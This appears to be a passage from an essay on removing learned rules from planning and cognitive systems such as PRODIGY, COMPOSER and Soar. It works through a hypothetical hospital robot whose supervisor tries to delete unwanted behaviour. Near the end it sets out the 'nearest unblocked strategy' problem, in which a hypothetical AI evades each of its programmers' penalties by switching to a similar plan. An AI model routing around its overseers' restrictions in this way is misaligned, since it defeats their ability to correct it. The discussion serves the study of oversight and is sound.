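Steven Minton coined the term "utility problem" after finding the problem in Morris, an earlier learning program. *The General Utility Problem in Machine Learning* (Holder, 1990) reports that Morris performed worse as its number of rules grew large. In *A Reply to Zito-Wolf's Book Review of Learning Search Control Knowledge*, Minton (1991) describes the problem and the techniques for handling it as the main contribution of his book on PRODIGY.

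The time spent checking control rules adds up because PRODIGY makes so many decisions. As it searches for a plan, it repeatedly chooses which point in the search to continue from, which goal to pursue, which operator to use and which objects to use it on. For each choice, it must check control rules against the current situation, which takes time whether or not a rule applies.

*Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* distinguishes slowdown caused by single rules that take very long to match from slowdown caused by the cumulative burden of many learned rules. Deleting one rule can fix the first kind, but it will hardly help a system with ten thousand rules that are each quick to match.

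Deletion is one of several remedies. Holder describes how Tambe and Rosenbloom restricted the form of Soar's learned rules, so that the time needed to match a rule grew only in proportion to its number of conditions. Soar then needed more rules to cover the same situations. Mooney, working with a theorem prover called Eggs, got better speed and accuracy by making only limited use of the learned rules. Minton instead let PRODIGY learn freely and then removed the rules that took more time than they saved.

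### Minton's measure

Minton defined the utility of a rule as

```
utility = (average saving × frequency of use) − average matching cost
```

*Explanation-Based Learning*, a set of university lecture notes, defines the terms. The average saving is the time a rule saves when PRODIGY uses it. The frequency is the probability that the rule applies when PRODIGY checks its conditions, and the matching cost is the time the check takes.

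Suppose a rule saves 10 seconds whenever it applies, applies on one check in 20, and takes 0.2 seconds to check. Its utility is 10 × 0.05 − 0.2, a gain of 0.3 seconds per check. If the same rule applied on only one check in 100, its utility would be 0.1 − 0.2, a loss of 0.1 seconds per check. PRODIGY would then discard it, even though it would still be correct and save 10 seconds each time it applied.

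A rule's utility also depends on how it is written, so PRODIGY might keep a short rule and discard a longer one with the same meaning. Because PRODIGY's explanations tend to produce long-winded rules, a compression step simplifies their conditions before PRODIGY evaluates their utility, partly by using facts about the domain. Minton reports that when he left those facts out in the blocks world, performance after learning fell by about 30%, though it was still significantly better than without learning. The facts had shortened only a third of the rules, by 19% on average.

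PRODIGY directly measures the time it spends matching a rule. The time a rule saves is harder to measure, because the planner no longer explores the dead ends that the rule helps it avoid. PRODIGY therefore estimates the saving from the single training example that produced the rule.

According to Gratch and DeJong's *COMPOSER* (1992), PRODIGY starts using a new rule immediately and keeps two running totals for it. One is the time spent matching the rule. The other is the rule's estimated saving, which grows each time the rule applies by the amount estimated from the example that produced it. If the total matching time exceeds the total estimated saving, PRODIGY removes the rule.

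An unusual first example can distort this total for a long time. Suppose PRODIGY learned a rule from a dead end that took 10 seconds to explore, but most dead ends of that kind take 1 second. Checking the rule 100 times at half a second each takes 50 seconds. If the rule applied ten times, PRODIGY estimates that it saved 100 seconds and keeps it. The rule actually saved about 10 seconds, so it slowed the planner by about 40 seconds overall.

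Minton's choice of training problems may have added to the error. He started PRODIGY on easy problems and gradually made them harder, because simple examples gave it better explanations. Gratch and DeJong (1992) point out in *An Analysis of Learning to Plan as a Search Problem* that if a rule's value changes systematically with problem difficulty, an estimate from such a series will be inaccurate.

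### How well it worked

Minton tested PRODIGY on several hundred randomly generated problems in three domains: stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms, and scheduling jobs in a workshop. Before the test, PRODIGY learned rules from selected problems and then went through a settling phase in which it only evaluated them. Zito-Wolf reports that it typically kept about 20% of the rules it generated. With those rules it solved problems two to three times as fast as without learning, close to its speed with hand-written control rules.

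Compression and the discarding of rules were both critical to this result, which is good evidence that PRODIGY ran faster without most of what it had learned. It is weaker evidence about any single rule, because Minton measured the surviving rules only as a set, and a set can perform well even if PRODIGY discarded some good rules and kept some bad ones.

Zito-Wolf found the speedup oddly modest. Search without guidance can take exponentially longer as problems grow, so rules that cut down the options at each step should help more on larger problems. Minton replied that he had stopped every attempt after a fixed time. The planner without learned rules often hit this limit on the larger problems, so the graphs did not show how long it would have taken.

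### Two rules and one dead end

PRODIGY values each rule as if it worked alone. Suppose control rules A and B each take 1 second to match, and both keep the planner out of the same dead end, which takes 10 seconds to explore. Either rule alone saves 9 seconds, because the planner spends 1 second instead of 10. With both in memory, the planner spends 2 seconds, so the pair saves 8.

Somebody now tests each rule by removing it alone from the full set. Whether A or B is removed, the planner finishes a second sooner, because the remaining rule still keeps it out of the dead end. Each rule appears to be worth −1, so the tester deletes both, and the planner goes back to spending 10 seconds in the dead end. Both measurements were accurate, but each was made while the other rule was still in place.

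PRODIGY's own accounting could err the other way, by counting the same saving twice. If both rules apply at the same decision, and PRODIGY estimated a 10-second saving for each, it credits them with a total of 20 seconds for avoiding a dead end that would have taken only 10. Both rules then look worth keeping, and the planner keeps spending time on one it doesn't need. Zito-Wolf mentions another distortion, in which ineffective rules dilute the savings that PRODIGY attributes to good ones.

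Rules can also depend on each other. Suppose the dead end has two entrances, rule A blocks one and rule B blocks the other, and the planner will explore the dead end once if either entrance is open. A alone saves no time, because the planner uses the other entrance, and matching A takes a second. Both rules are needed to keep the planner out.

| Value in seconds | A and B block the same way in | A and B block different ways in |
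|---|---|---|
| A alone | +9 | −1 |
| B alone | +9 | −1 |
| Both | +8 | +8 |
| B, once A is in memory | −1 | +9 |

The pair saves 8 seconds in either case. A supervisor who knew only that total could not tell whether deleting B would make PRODIGY one second faster or nine seconds slower.

Trying every combination of rules is infeasible for all but the smallest sets. In the robot-and-rooms domain, PRODIGY's learning module produced 57 distinguishable rules for the problems that Gratch and DeJong used. They estimated that a planner could adopt such rules in about 10⁷⁶ different sequences. If rules didn't interact, 57 separate evaluations would be enough, so it is appealing to assume that they don't. Gratch and DeJong list both PRODIGY and Soar among the systems that make this assumption.

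The problem gets worse because PRODIGY learns and discards other rules while it gathers statistics on each one. The total for B may therefore combine problems on which A was active with problems on which it wasn't. Such a total doesn't measure B's value in any one set of rules.

### How COMPOSER measures a rule

COMPOSER, the program that Gratch and DeJong built to deal with these faults, uses PRODIGY's planner and its rule-learning module. What differs is how it decides which rules to adopt. It starts from a definition of how good a whole planner is:

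```
U(planner) = − Σ  cost(planner, problem) × probability(problem)
```

The sum runs over all the problems the planner might meet, and the cost is the time it takes to solve each one. The value of a rule is then the difference it makes to a particular planner:

```
ΔU(rule | planner) = U(planner + rule) − U(planner)
```

The bar means "given", so a rule's value is defined only relative to the planner it joins, including the rules that planner already has.

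The obvious way to find this difference is to solve every problem with and without the rule. For n candidate rules, that means solving each problem n + 1 times, which Gratch and DeJong considered too expensive. COMPOSER gets its figures for all the candidates from one run:

1. It solves a training problem using only the rules it has already adopted. At the start there are none.
2. It learns new rules from that attempt and puts them on a list of candidates.
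3. While it solves problems, it checks the candidates' conditions and records where each one would have applied, but it doesn't let them influence the search.
4. After each problem, it works out which parts of the search each candidate would have avoided. It adds up the time spent there and subtracts the time spent matching the candidate.
5. It averages these figures over successive problems until it is confident that a candidate's value is above or below zero.
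6. It drops candidates that are reliably harmful. If any are reliably helpful, it adopts the one with the highest value.
7. After adopting a rule, it discards all its statistics on the remaining candidates and starts measuring them again.

The reset in Step 7 follows from the definition. The old figures measured each candidate's value to a planner without the new rule, and the planner now has that rule. Dropping a candidate requires no reset, because the candidate never affected the search.

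When A and B block the same way into the dead end, COMPOSER first finds that each would save 9 seconds. If it adopts A, it discards its figure for B. On later problems A keeps the planner out of the dead end, so B saves nothing and still takes a second to match. COMPOSER therefore drops B and keeps only A. It fails when the two rules block different ways in. Each rule looks harmful alone, so COMPOSER drops both and never finds that together they would have saved 8 seconds. Gratch and DeJong acknowledge this weakness, which comes from adding one rule at a time.

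How many problems COMPOSER needs for step 5 depends on how much a rule's value varies. It stops when

```
V² / X² < n / a²
```

where n is the number of problems so far, X is the rule's average value over them, V² is the variance, and a is a constant that depends on the error rate the user will accept. A rule whose value is large and steady passes this test quickly. One that helps a lot on some problems and hurts on others needs many more. In practice COMPOSER needed 15 problems on average, and never more than 85.

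COMPOSER's candidates are in effect disabled rules whose conditions the planner still checks. A supervisor would find it useful to be able to put a rule in this state. A technician could replay the hospital robot's deliveries in a simulator with L3 in this state and list every door the rule would have rejected. One run could cover many rules, whereas disabling rules one at a time takes a run for each.

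The method only works well for rules that remove options. If a reject rule would have pruned part of a search, the planner has already explored that part, so COMPOSER can measure how long that took. A prefer rule might have sent the planner somewhere it never went, and COMPOSER would have to run the planner again to find out what would have happened there. The same limit would apply to the robot, whose log could show that a rule would have favoured the east corridor but not what the robot would have met there.

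### PRODIGY and COMPOSER compared

Gratch and DeJong trained each system on 100 problems, timed it on another 100, and repeated this eight times with different problems. They used three domains. STRIPS, named after an early planner, is the robot-and-rooms domain from Minton's tests. AB-World and BIN-World came from later studies in which PRODIGY had learned rules that slowed it down. The table gives the average time for the 100 test problems and the average number of rules each system adopted.

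| | STRIPS | AB-World | BIN-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 2,323 s | 266 s | 346 s |
| PRODIGY | 622 s, 20 rules | 311 s, 11 rules | 6,020 s, 2 rules |
| COMPOSER | 382 s, 4 rules | 210 s, 1 rule | 346 s, no rules |

The table can't show how often PRODIGY's accounting fails, because two of the domains were already known to cause problems. In STRIPS, which is the fairer test, PRODIGY's rules made the planner almost four times as fast, while COMPOSER's made it six times as fast with a fifth as many rules.

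In BIN-World, PRODIGY's two rules made the planner 17 times slower than it had been before learning. Gratch and DeJong mention one rule that took a great deal of computation to apply. PRODIGY kept it, despite having a procedure for removing exactly this kind of rule, while COMPOSER soon dropped it.

Gratch and DeJong also tested a criterion for judging a rule by how PRODIGY derived it, which requires no measurement. Oren Etzioni had proposed that control rules help if their explanations are not recursive, meaning that no step in the explanation of a fact relies on another instance of the same kind of fact. A system that adopted only such rules did worst in all three domains. The best rules were nonrecursive, but so were many harmful ones. For a supervisor, this suggests that a property shared by all the good rules may still be a poor test for finding the bad ones.

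COMPOSER makes mistakes too. Gratch and DeJong had set it to accept an error rate of 10%. Over the 24 trials it adopted 43 rules, of which 39 made the planner faster and four made it slower, which is close to that rate. The errors tended to be small. Gratch and DeJong also checked COMPOSER's measurements by running the planner with and without individual rules, and found a fault in their program. When there were many candidate rules, it undercounted the time spent matching the harmful ones, so these looked less harmful than they were, though the fault never made a harmful rule look helpful.

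A rival method called PALO gives stronger guarantees than COMPOSER, but it adopted no rules within the 100 training problems. When Gratch and DeJong let it continue in AB-World, it found a better rule set than COMPOSER had, though it needed far more training to do so.

COMPOSER's smaller rule sets would suit a supervisor who wants to read every rule. Reading four rules takes a few minutes. Each has been shown to contribute something the others don't, so deleting one is more likely to make a difference. Davis and King expected this of programs with no redundant rules.

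### Removing correct knowledge at random

Markovitch and Scott (1988), in *The Role of Forgetting in Learning*, experimented with a program that learned to find its way through state spaces, which are networks of situations connected by possible moves. Most of the knowledge the program acquired had negative value, even though that knowledge was correct and came from solving similar problems. This was the program that kept improving as its rules were deleted at random, until about 90% of them were gone.

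Redundancy is one possible reason why such a crude method can work. If ten rules all keep a planner out of the same 10-second dead end, and each takes 1 second to match, together they save nothing, because matching them takes as long as exploring the dead end. Deleting any nine, without examining them, makes the planner 9 seconds faster, but deleting the tenth as well removes the whole gain. Markovitch and Scott found that the value of knowledge depended on what other knowledge the program had, which is consistent with this explanation, though their program's rules may not have overlapped so completely.

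Programs that generalise from examples may learn wrong rules, so deleting rules can improve their accuracy as well as their speed. Holder cites Michalski's work on AQ, a program that describes a concept by a list of alternative conditions. Keeping only the alternative that covered the most examples, and matching it loosely, gave more accurate answers than using the full list. Quinlan similarly found that pruning the rules derived from a decision tree made them more accurate on new cases. Markovitch and Scott's result is more surprising, because the knowledge they removed was correct.

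These experiments are somewhat encouraging for an overseer, because they show that a system can lose much correct knowledge and get better at its task. But they also show that a good result after a deletion is no evidence that the deleted rule was faulty. If the hospital robot delivers faster after a technician removes a rule, the rule may have been correct but unnecessary.

### What a measure of speed leaves out

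PRODIGY's designers could count only time because its planner, as Veloso and colleagues explain, carries out plans in simulation first. If a partial plan turns out to be disastrous, nothing happens in the world, and the planner backtracks and tries something else. It accepts a plan only if the simulated steps reach the goal. So if PRODIGY wrongly discards a rule that rejects a dead end, the planner only loses time exploring the dead end before it backtracks.

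That protection covers only what is in the planner's domain description. Suppose the hospital robot plans its routes this way, and a supervisor has written a rule that rejects the corridor past the chemotherapy ward because patients there catch infections easily. The planner's base rules don't cover infection, so the simulation accepts a route down that corridor because it reaches the goal. That route may well be the shortest, and the supervisor's rule makes the planner look for a longer one. By Minton's measure, the rule saves nothing and takes time at every check, so PRODIGY would discard it if its accounting applied to the rule.

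PRODIGY could discard a rule against a rare danger even if the rule saved time. If the rule applied on one check in 10,000 and saved 10 seconds, its average saving would be a thousandth of a second per check. PRODIGY would discard it if matching took two thousandths of a second per check. COMPOSER's definition of utility also gives rare problems little weight, because it weights each problem by its probability. A planner with higher utility is not guaranteed to be safer on any particular problem, just as Gratch and DeJong note that it is not guaranteed to be faster.

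Learned rules can also make a system faster but its answers worse. Tambe and Rosenbloom's *On the Masking Effect* describes how a problem solver may find a solution with its learned rules but miss a better one it would have found without them. Someone who measured only time would count those rules as an improvement, so detecting the loss in quality requires comparing the solutions themselves.

Gratch and DeJong say that their approach could apply to measures other than speed, and they mention that other researchers have used solution quality and the probability of reaching the goal. A supervisor could count night-time ward entries instead of seconds and keep the rest of the procedure. The rules would still interact, so two rules that each kept the robot out of an isolation ward would both look useless when tested one at a time.

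A single score also lets a gain on one measure make up for a loss on another. Holder's program, Peak, avoids this by setting a separate threshold for each goal, such as correctness and response time. When Peak misses a threshold, it tries a change to its knowledge and replays past problems. It keeps the change only if that fixes the failure without making Peak miss another threshold. If one threshold were zero entries into the chemotherapy corridor, such a program would not delete the supervisor's rule, however much time that saved, as long as at least one of the replayed deliveries had a shorter route through the corridor.

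## Does the ability disappear with the rule?

Forgetting rules to save time makes sense only if the system can do without them or work them out again. Derbinsky and Laird made this a condition of their method, and Kennedy and De Jong relied on it when they inferred that excising chunks had left the tank's abilities intact. A supervisor who deletes a rule to stop a behaviour needs a system that can neither produce the behaviour without the rule nor work the rule out again. Premise 4 of the case for removal, that the behaviour doesn't come back, is usually false for a shortcut like L1.

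### What happens when L1 goes

Suppose the supervisor deletes L1, and the robot comes to a junction without a parcel. The robot reaches the impasse that first produced L1, works through B1 and B2 again, and goes through the same door as before, so the deletion only delays it briefly at one junction. If learning is on, Soar also stores L1 again.

With a parcel, the robot doesn't even pause, because L2 goes straight from the three facts it tests to deliver-through(d). Soar used L1 to build L2, but L2's conditions don't refer to L1, so L2 works just as well without it.

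An agent can work out any correct chunk again, just as the robot works out L1. According to Soar's manual, if something stopped such a chunk from firing, the agent would repeat the original reasoning and produce the same results. Deleting a correct chunk therefore changes how long the agent takes but not what it concludes, as long as the agent still has the knowledge behind the chunk and enough time to use it.

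The documentation for Soar's *chunk* command describes a tool that would test this, *record-utility*, which Soar's developers have not implemented yet. When a chunk matched, the tool would keep it from firing and time the impasse that followed. Soar should then learn a duplicate of the chunk, and the tool would flag any rule for which no impasse or no duplicate appeared. Those flags would help a supervisor pick out the rules whose deletion might make a lasting difference.

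Deleting an incorrect chunk does change behaviour, though perhaps only once. Suppose again that the robot's reasoning was guided by a preference against doors with stairs behind them, but L1 has no condition about stairs. After the supervisor excises L1, the robot reasons about the next junction from scratch, applies the preference, and avoids the stairs. But Soar then builds a chunk from that reasoning and again leaves out the preference, so the fault returns at the following junction. A setting called *add-osk* makes Soar trace the relevant preferences too. The command's documentation describes the resulting chunks as more specific and "possibly more correct".

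### Keeping a rule from coming back

The simplest way to prevent relearning is to turn chunking off, which a user can do at any point in a run. The robot can then no longer store L1, but it still picks the same door by opening a substate at every junction and working through B1 and B2. Soar also builds a temporary rule, called a justification, for each result and discards it when its conditions stop matching.

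Soar can also restrict learning to chosen states. Under the *except* setting, which the command's documentation also calls *unflagged*, Soar learns in every state except those where a rule has carried out the action *dont-learn*. The opposite setting, *only* or *flagged*, limits learning to states where a rule has carried out *force-learn*. A supervisor could write a rule that applies *dont-learn* in every substate where the robot is choosing between doors. L1 would then stay deleted while the robot went on learning about lifts and charging points.

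These settings select states rather than individual rules, so the supervisor's rule would also block every useful chunk the robot might have learned while choosing between doors. Soar's developers provide the settings for debugging and practical development, and do not treat them as part of their theory of learning. Soar also doesn't keep a list of banned rules. The manual lists seven situations in which a result doesn't lead to a new chunk, and they don't include the case where the user has already excised the same chunk.

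A relearned rule is also easy to miss. By default, Soar names each chunk partly by the number of the decision cycle in which it formed, so L1 would come back under a different name. A script that checked for the old name would report that the rule was still gone. Having Soar print every new rule as it learns it is safer, as is using the *interrupt* setting, which stops the agent each time it forms one.

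Sometimes a supervisor wants the system to relearn a rule after it is removed. If someone has corrected B1 so that a passable door must also be free of building work, L1 and L2 are out of date. The supervisor can excise both and leave learning on, and Soar will build new versions from the corrected B1, with the extra condition included.

### Rules that hold something new

L1 is an example of symbol-level learning, in which a system explicitly stores what its knowledge already implied. Knowledge-level learning adds something its knowledge did not imply. Zito-Wolf remarked that chunking can only restate existing knowledge, which suggests that Soar is limited to the symbol level. In *Knowledge Level Learning in Soar*, Rosenbloom, Laird and Newell (1987) found a way around this limit and tested it on two simple memory tasks, recognition and recall.

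The approach in Rosenbloom and Aasman's *Knowledge Level and Inductive Uses of Chunking (EBL)* depends on separating what a system can construct from what it believes. In their example, a system is told that Fred, a dolphin, is warm-blooded. It could explain this by supposing that dolphins are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded, even if it had previously taken dolphins for fish. It could have constructed the same explanation without being told about Fred, but would have had little reason to believe it. In the extreme case, the base rules can generate every possible piece of knowledge, and the system believes none of it until an example selects a piece to store as believed.

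Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird (1989), in *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar*, used this method to teach Soar facts such as "Fido is a dog". Soar started with the 26 letters and a few relations, such as "isa" and "color". When it received a fact, it assembled a copy from these parts. Because the assembly didn't depend on the original input, Soar could use the resulting chunk to recall the fact after the input was gone.

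If a supervisor removes that chunk, Soar can still assemble "Fido is a dog", but it can also assemble "Fido is a cat" and has no basis for choosing between them. The knowledge is lost until someone supplies it again. Premise 4 is therefore much more plausible for memorised facts than for shortcuts.

One fact may be stored across several rules. Soar learned one set of rules to recognise the parts of a fact and another set to recall them, so deleting a recall rule leaves the recognition rule behind. It also learned rules for finding the right object in memory. After Soar had learned about Fred the cat, Fido the dog and Carl the dog, it found Carl by starting at Fred, moving to "cat" because the second letter was an *a*, and then moving to Carl because the third was an *r*. Deleting the rule that leads from Fred to "cat" would also leave Soar unable to reach the facts about Carl, even though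 the rules holding them would still be in memory.

Learning from several examples spreads knowledge across even more rules. Rosenbloom and Aasman had Soar learn what makes an object "good", first from a large square object on wheels and then from a large elliptical one on tracks. From the wheeled object, Soar stored all the descriptions that might matter, including "wheeled", "mobile" and "square". From the tracked object, it learned four further rules, each rejecting a description that no longer fitted. If someone removed the rule that rejects "wheeled", Soar would again treat wheels as a possible requirement for a good object. It could not correct this by reasoning alone and would need another example of a good object without wheels.

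The numbers that Soar adjusts by reinforcement learning are also new knowledge, which is why Derbinsky and Laird's method never removed the rules that contained them. If a supervisor removes such a rule but the robot still gets the same reward for taking the same shortcut, practice will gradually restore the preference.

An adjusted number may also have influenced other rules before it was deleted. According to the manual, Soar does not store a chunk if the reasoning behind it involved choices made at random or based on such numbers. However, the documentation for the *chunk* command lists the filter for this as not yet enabled. A stored chunk could preserve a preference after the number behind it was deleted, so a supervisor would have to test the installed version.

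Current Soar has separate memories for facts and for past episodes, where knowledge can remain after a rule is removed. Suppose someone instructs the robot to take blood samples by the east lift, and the robot stores the instruction as a fact. When it needs the instruction, it recalls it into a substate and acts on it, and Soar may build a chunk that doesn't test for the instruction. The manual recommends this design for agents that learn from instructions, because they would otherwise need the instruction again every time. The supervisor has to remove both the instruction and the chunk, because the chunk still sends the robot to the east lift if only the instruction is deleted, and the robot recalls the instruction and relearns the chunk if only the chunk is excised.

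### Removing every derivation

Logicians have a theory of how to remove a conclusion, as opposed to one sentence that states it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes the standard version, called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set K that contains all its own logical consequences. Contracting K by a sentence p produces a smaller set, K ÷ p. Three of AGM's six basic postulates bear directly on deletion:

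- **Success:** K ÷ p does not imply p, unless p is a logical truth.
- **Inclusion:** K ÷ p contains nothing that K did not.
- **Recovery:** adding p back to K ÷ p restores everything that was in K.

Excising L1 fails Success, because B1 and B2 still imply everything that L1 does.

No real program can store all the consequences of its knowledge. A production system is more like a belief base, which is a set of sentences that need not include everything they imply. Oveisi, Delgrande and colleagues (2017) note that belief bases are usually finite and so easier to represent in a machine.

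Sven Ove Hansson's method of kernel contraction shows what a complete removal from a belief base involves. For a base A and an unwanted conclusion p, a p-kernel is a minimal set of sentences that implies p:

```
X is a p-kernel of A if
    X is a subset of A,
    X implies p, and
    no proper subset of X implies p
```

To remove p, someone lists all the p-kernels and deletes at least one member of each, because the system can still derive p from any kernel left intact.

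Take p to be deliver-through(d), when door d is unlocked and on the shortest route and the robot has a parcel. Assume that these facts are fixed, since otherwise locking the door would also work. The robot has three kernels:

```
{B1, B2, B3}     {L1, B3}     {L2}
```

L2 is a kernel by itself, so every complete removal must include it. B3 belongs to both of the other kernels, so deleting B3 as well finishes the job. To keep B3, the supervisor has to delete L1 and either B1 or B2. That gives three minimal removals:

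| Rules deleted | What the robot can still do | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| L2, B3 | Choose doors when it has no parcel to deliver | Delivering parcels through any door |
| L2, L1, B1 | Choose a door that it learns is passable in some other way, and deliver through it | Treating unlocked doors as passable |
| L2, L1, B2 | Tell which doors are passable, and deliver through one that a person chooses | Choosing doors itself |

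Deleting L2 and B3 removes the fewest rules but stops all deliveries, which are the robot's main job. Deleting L2, L1 and B2 removes one more rule, but the robot can still deliver parcels if a person picks the doors. The number of deleted rules is therefore a poor measure of how much useful ability the robot loses. The supervisor has to know what else each rule is for, and base rules tend to have many uses.

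If the supervisor objects only to deliveries through the pharmacy door, all three removals take away too much, because d stands for any door. The inclusion postulate rules out the obvious repair, adding an exception. In practice, the supervisor can ignore the postulate, add "and not pharmacy-door(d)" to B3, and excise L2. With learning on, Soar would build a new L2 from the corrected B3. The new rule should contain the exception, because chunking can copy a test for something's absence if the test is on the state above the substate.

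Recovery fails for belief bases, so the supervisor should save the text of every deleted rule. Suppose someone deletes L2 and B3 and later reloads only L2. The robot can again deliver through unlocked doors on its shortest route, but it still can't deliver through a door a person has chosen off that route, because that requires B3.

In larger systems, the number of kernels, or minimal derivations, can grow quickly. If a conclusion takes ten steps and either of two rules can perform each step, it has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, minimal derivations. Removing the conclusion completely still takes only two deletions, because deleting both rules for any one step breaks every derivation. So a supervisor who looks for a step that all the derivations share may not need to list them all.

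Kernel contraction also assumes that deleting a sentence never adds a conclusion. This holds in classical logic but not for the robot, which starts using ward doors at night if someone deletes L3. Kernels include the rules that support an action but omit those, like L3, that prevent one.

### Withdrawing what a deleted rule supported

Two systems can reach the same conclusions and still respond differently to the same deletion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Abe and Bob. Abe believes the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and, separately, that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Bob believes the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. Both expect her to vote for it. When they learn the party won't support the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob expects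 her to vote against it.

A new robot with only B1, B2 and B3 will choose the same doors as an experienced robot that also has L1 and L2. If the supervisor deletes B1 from both, the new robot can no longer choose a door, but the experienced one still chooses as before. In belief-base theory, if an agent holds a belief only because other beliefs imply it, the agent loses that belief when its support is removed. Soar, by contrast, treats a chunk as independent as soon as it is stored.

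A truth maintenance system is a program that keeps track of this support. Jon Doyle developed an influential one in 1979. It stores each conclusion with one or more justifications, which list what the conclusion rests on. When someone withdraws an item, the program finds the conclusions that depended on it and checks whether each has another valid justification. It withdraws those that don't, then checks whatever depended on them. If two conclusions are supported only by each other, it withdraws both, because a valid chain of support can't be circular.

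The delivery robot's dependency records would look like this:

```
L1  rests on  B1 and B2
L2  rests on  L1 and B3
```

If the supervisor withdraws B1, L1 loses its only justification and is removed. L2 depends on L1, so it is removed too. These records save the supervisor from having to identify and delete all three rules, because withdrawing any one of B1, B2 or B3 is enough to remove deliver-through(d).

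Truth maintenance solves the problem of outdated shortcuts, but it doesn't prevent the system from re-deriving a withdrawn rule. If the supervisor tries to withdraw only the learned rule L1, the base rules B1 and B2 still justify it. To remove L1, the supervisor has to give up B1 or B2, and the records don't show which loss would do less harm.

Johan de Kleer's 1986 assumption-based system comes closer to listing the options. It labels each conclusion with the minimal sets of assumptions from which it can be derived. If the supervisor entered all five rules as assumptions, the label for deliver-through(d) would be the three kernels above. But both kinds of system use only the derivations that a problem solver has reported to them, so they would omit any derivation the robot has never worked out.

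Soar can keep similar records for chunks but doesn't use them to withdraw rules. Its *explain* command can record the rule firings behind every chunk, but the user has to turn recording on before the agent learns the chunk. According to the manual, the developers often leave it recording everything while they debug. Soar's *excise* command can delete whole classes of rules, but the chunks built from a given rule aren't one of those classes. A chunk's default name gives a small clue, because Soar adds an *x* and a number if it built the chunk from another chunk. L2's name would show that it was built from another chunk, but not that the other chunk was L1. A supervisor who wants deleting a rule to also delete the chunks built from it would have to write a program that follows the explainer's records.

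### When the system finds another way

Even when a supervisor removes every way of deriving one conclusion, a system that pursues a goal may reach that goal by other means. Suppose the supervisor wants to keep the robot out of the pharmacy and removes every way it could conclude that it should use the pharmacy door. This keeps out a robot that only follows the five rules, but a robot that plans its own routes may find that it can also enter through the storeroom.

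Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, calls this the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates it with an imagined AI whose goal is human happiness. As the AI becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. Its programmers add a penalty for that, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise a list of drugs, so it looks for a new drug not on the list. When they forbid it to administer any drug by force, it plans to pay people to do so, and later to advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily. Each penalty excludes the plan the programmers noticed, and the AI switches to the most similar plan that the penalty doesn't cover.

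The argument has three preconditions:

1. The system searches for whatever meets some criterion, so if the search can't use one option, it may find a similar one that meets the same criterion.
2. There are too many possible options for the programmers to be sure that they have described all the relevant ones.
3. The system has no exact definition of what the programmers value.

Noughts and crosses fails the second condition. A programmer who doesn't want a program to play in the centre can check all nine squares and see that no other is strategically almost the same. Chess is far more complicated, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its programmers don't need endless patches to say which positions are good. An early, weak chess program might still have behaved as Yudkowsky describes. If it kept moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some strange reason,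 banning that move might have led it to move the queen to the left edge instead.

A Soar agent that picks among a few fixed operators mostly avoids the problem, because a supervisor can list everything it might do. PRODIGY meets the first condition in any domain, since its planner looks for any sequence of steps that reaches the goal. Whether it meets the second depends on the domain description. In a hospital with six doors, a supervisor could check every route into the pharmacy. That becomes much harder if the robot can also open hatches, ask visitors for help or hand over its parcel.

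Deleting a learned rule is an even weaker measure than the penalties in Yudkowsky's story. A penalty makes the unwanted option less attractive, whereas deleting a shortcut leaves the option as attractive as before, so the search may find it again. A rule that rejects the pharmacy door is closer to a penalty and, like a penalty, leaves the storeroom open.

One commenter on the Arbital page accepts most of this reasoning but questions its practical importance. The commenter doubts that anyone will build a system that maximises an explicit goal and then rules out bad solutions one by one, because that approach looks hopeless from the start. Yudkowsky argues that advanced systems will probably end up maximising something over a wide range of options, even if their designers had another plan. The argument is a prediction about capable systems, and its main evidence is that people often respond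 to a new law by finding the nearest practice that is still legal.

As an alternative, Arbital suggests listing what a system may do instead of what it may not. For the delivery robot, the supervisor could add the condition approved(d) to B2 and approve doors one at a time. The storeroom door would then be closed to the robot unless somebody had approved it. But the supervisor would also have to excise L1 and L2, which lack the new condition.

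## Does deleting one rule leave other behaviour unchanged?

Premise 3 of the case for removal is that deleting a rule stops the unwanted behaviour and changes little else. Being able to delete L3 without editing L1 or L2 doesn't guarantee this, because once L3 is deleted, the robot goes through ward doors at night.

*The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 2013; written in 1986) distinguishes two ideas that people had called the modularity of rules. A rule set is syntactically modular if a person can add or delete a rule without rewriting any other and the program still runs. It is semantically modular if adding or deleting a rule doesn't change the meaning or correctness of the others. Davis and King's account of why rules are easy to remove is one of the passages where Heckerman and Horvitz found the two ideas mixed together.

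Production rules are syntactically modular by design. Heckerman and Horvitz argue that rules stating certainties are semantically modular as well. Their example is the rule that if A and B are parallel lines, they do not intersect. Adding or deleting other rules cannot make this rule false. A new rule might contradict it, but they treat this as a special case.

Uncertain rules, which state how strongly one thing suggests another, are different. How much such a rule should change the program's confidence in a conclusion depends on the information the program already has. Heckerman and Horvitz conclude that uncertain rules are still easy to add and delete but rarely have semantic modularity.

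### Two rules in MYCIN

Their main case is MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s that diagnosed infections. Each of its rules has a certainty factor between −1 and 1, which measures how much the evidence should raise or lower belief in a hypothesis. Take two rules with invented numbers:

```
M1  grows-in-clumps → staphylococcus    (0.6)
M2  gram-positive → staphylococcus      (0.5)
```

("Gram-positive" means that the bacterium holds a particular laboratory stain.) When two positive factors x and y support the same hypothesis, MYCIN combines them as x + y − xy, which here gives 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8. Deleting M2 lowers the total to 0.6, and deleting M1 lowers it to 0.5. Either way, the remaining rule keeps its original factor. Heckerman (2013), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, explains that MYCIN's creators left prior evidence out of the factors to keep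 the rules modular.

Keeping the old number is correct only under a strong assumption. According to Heckerman and Horvitz, when several pieces of evidence bear on one hypothesis H, the rules are semantically modular if and only if

```
p(E | H and e) = p(E | H)
p(E | not H and e) = p(E | not H)
```

where E is the new evidence and e is any of the other evidence. In the example, if an infection is staphylococcal, knowing that the bacteria grow in clumps must not change the chance that they are gram-positive. The same must hold if the infection is something else.

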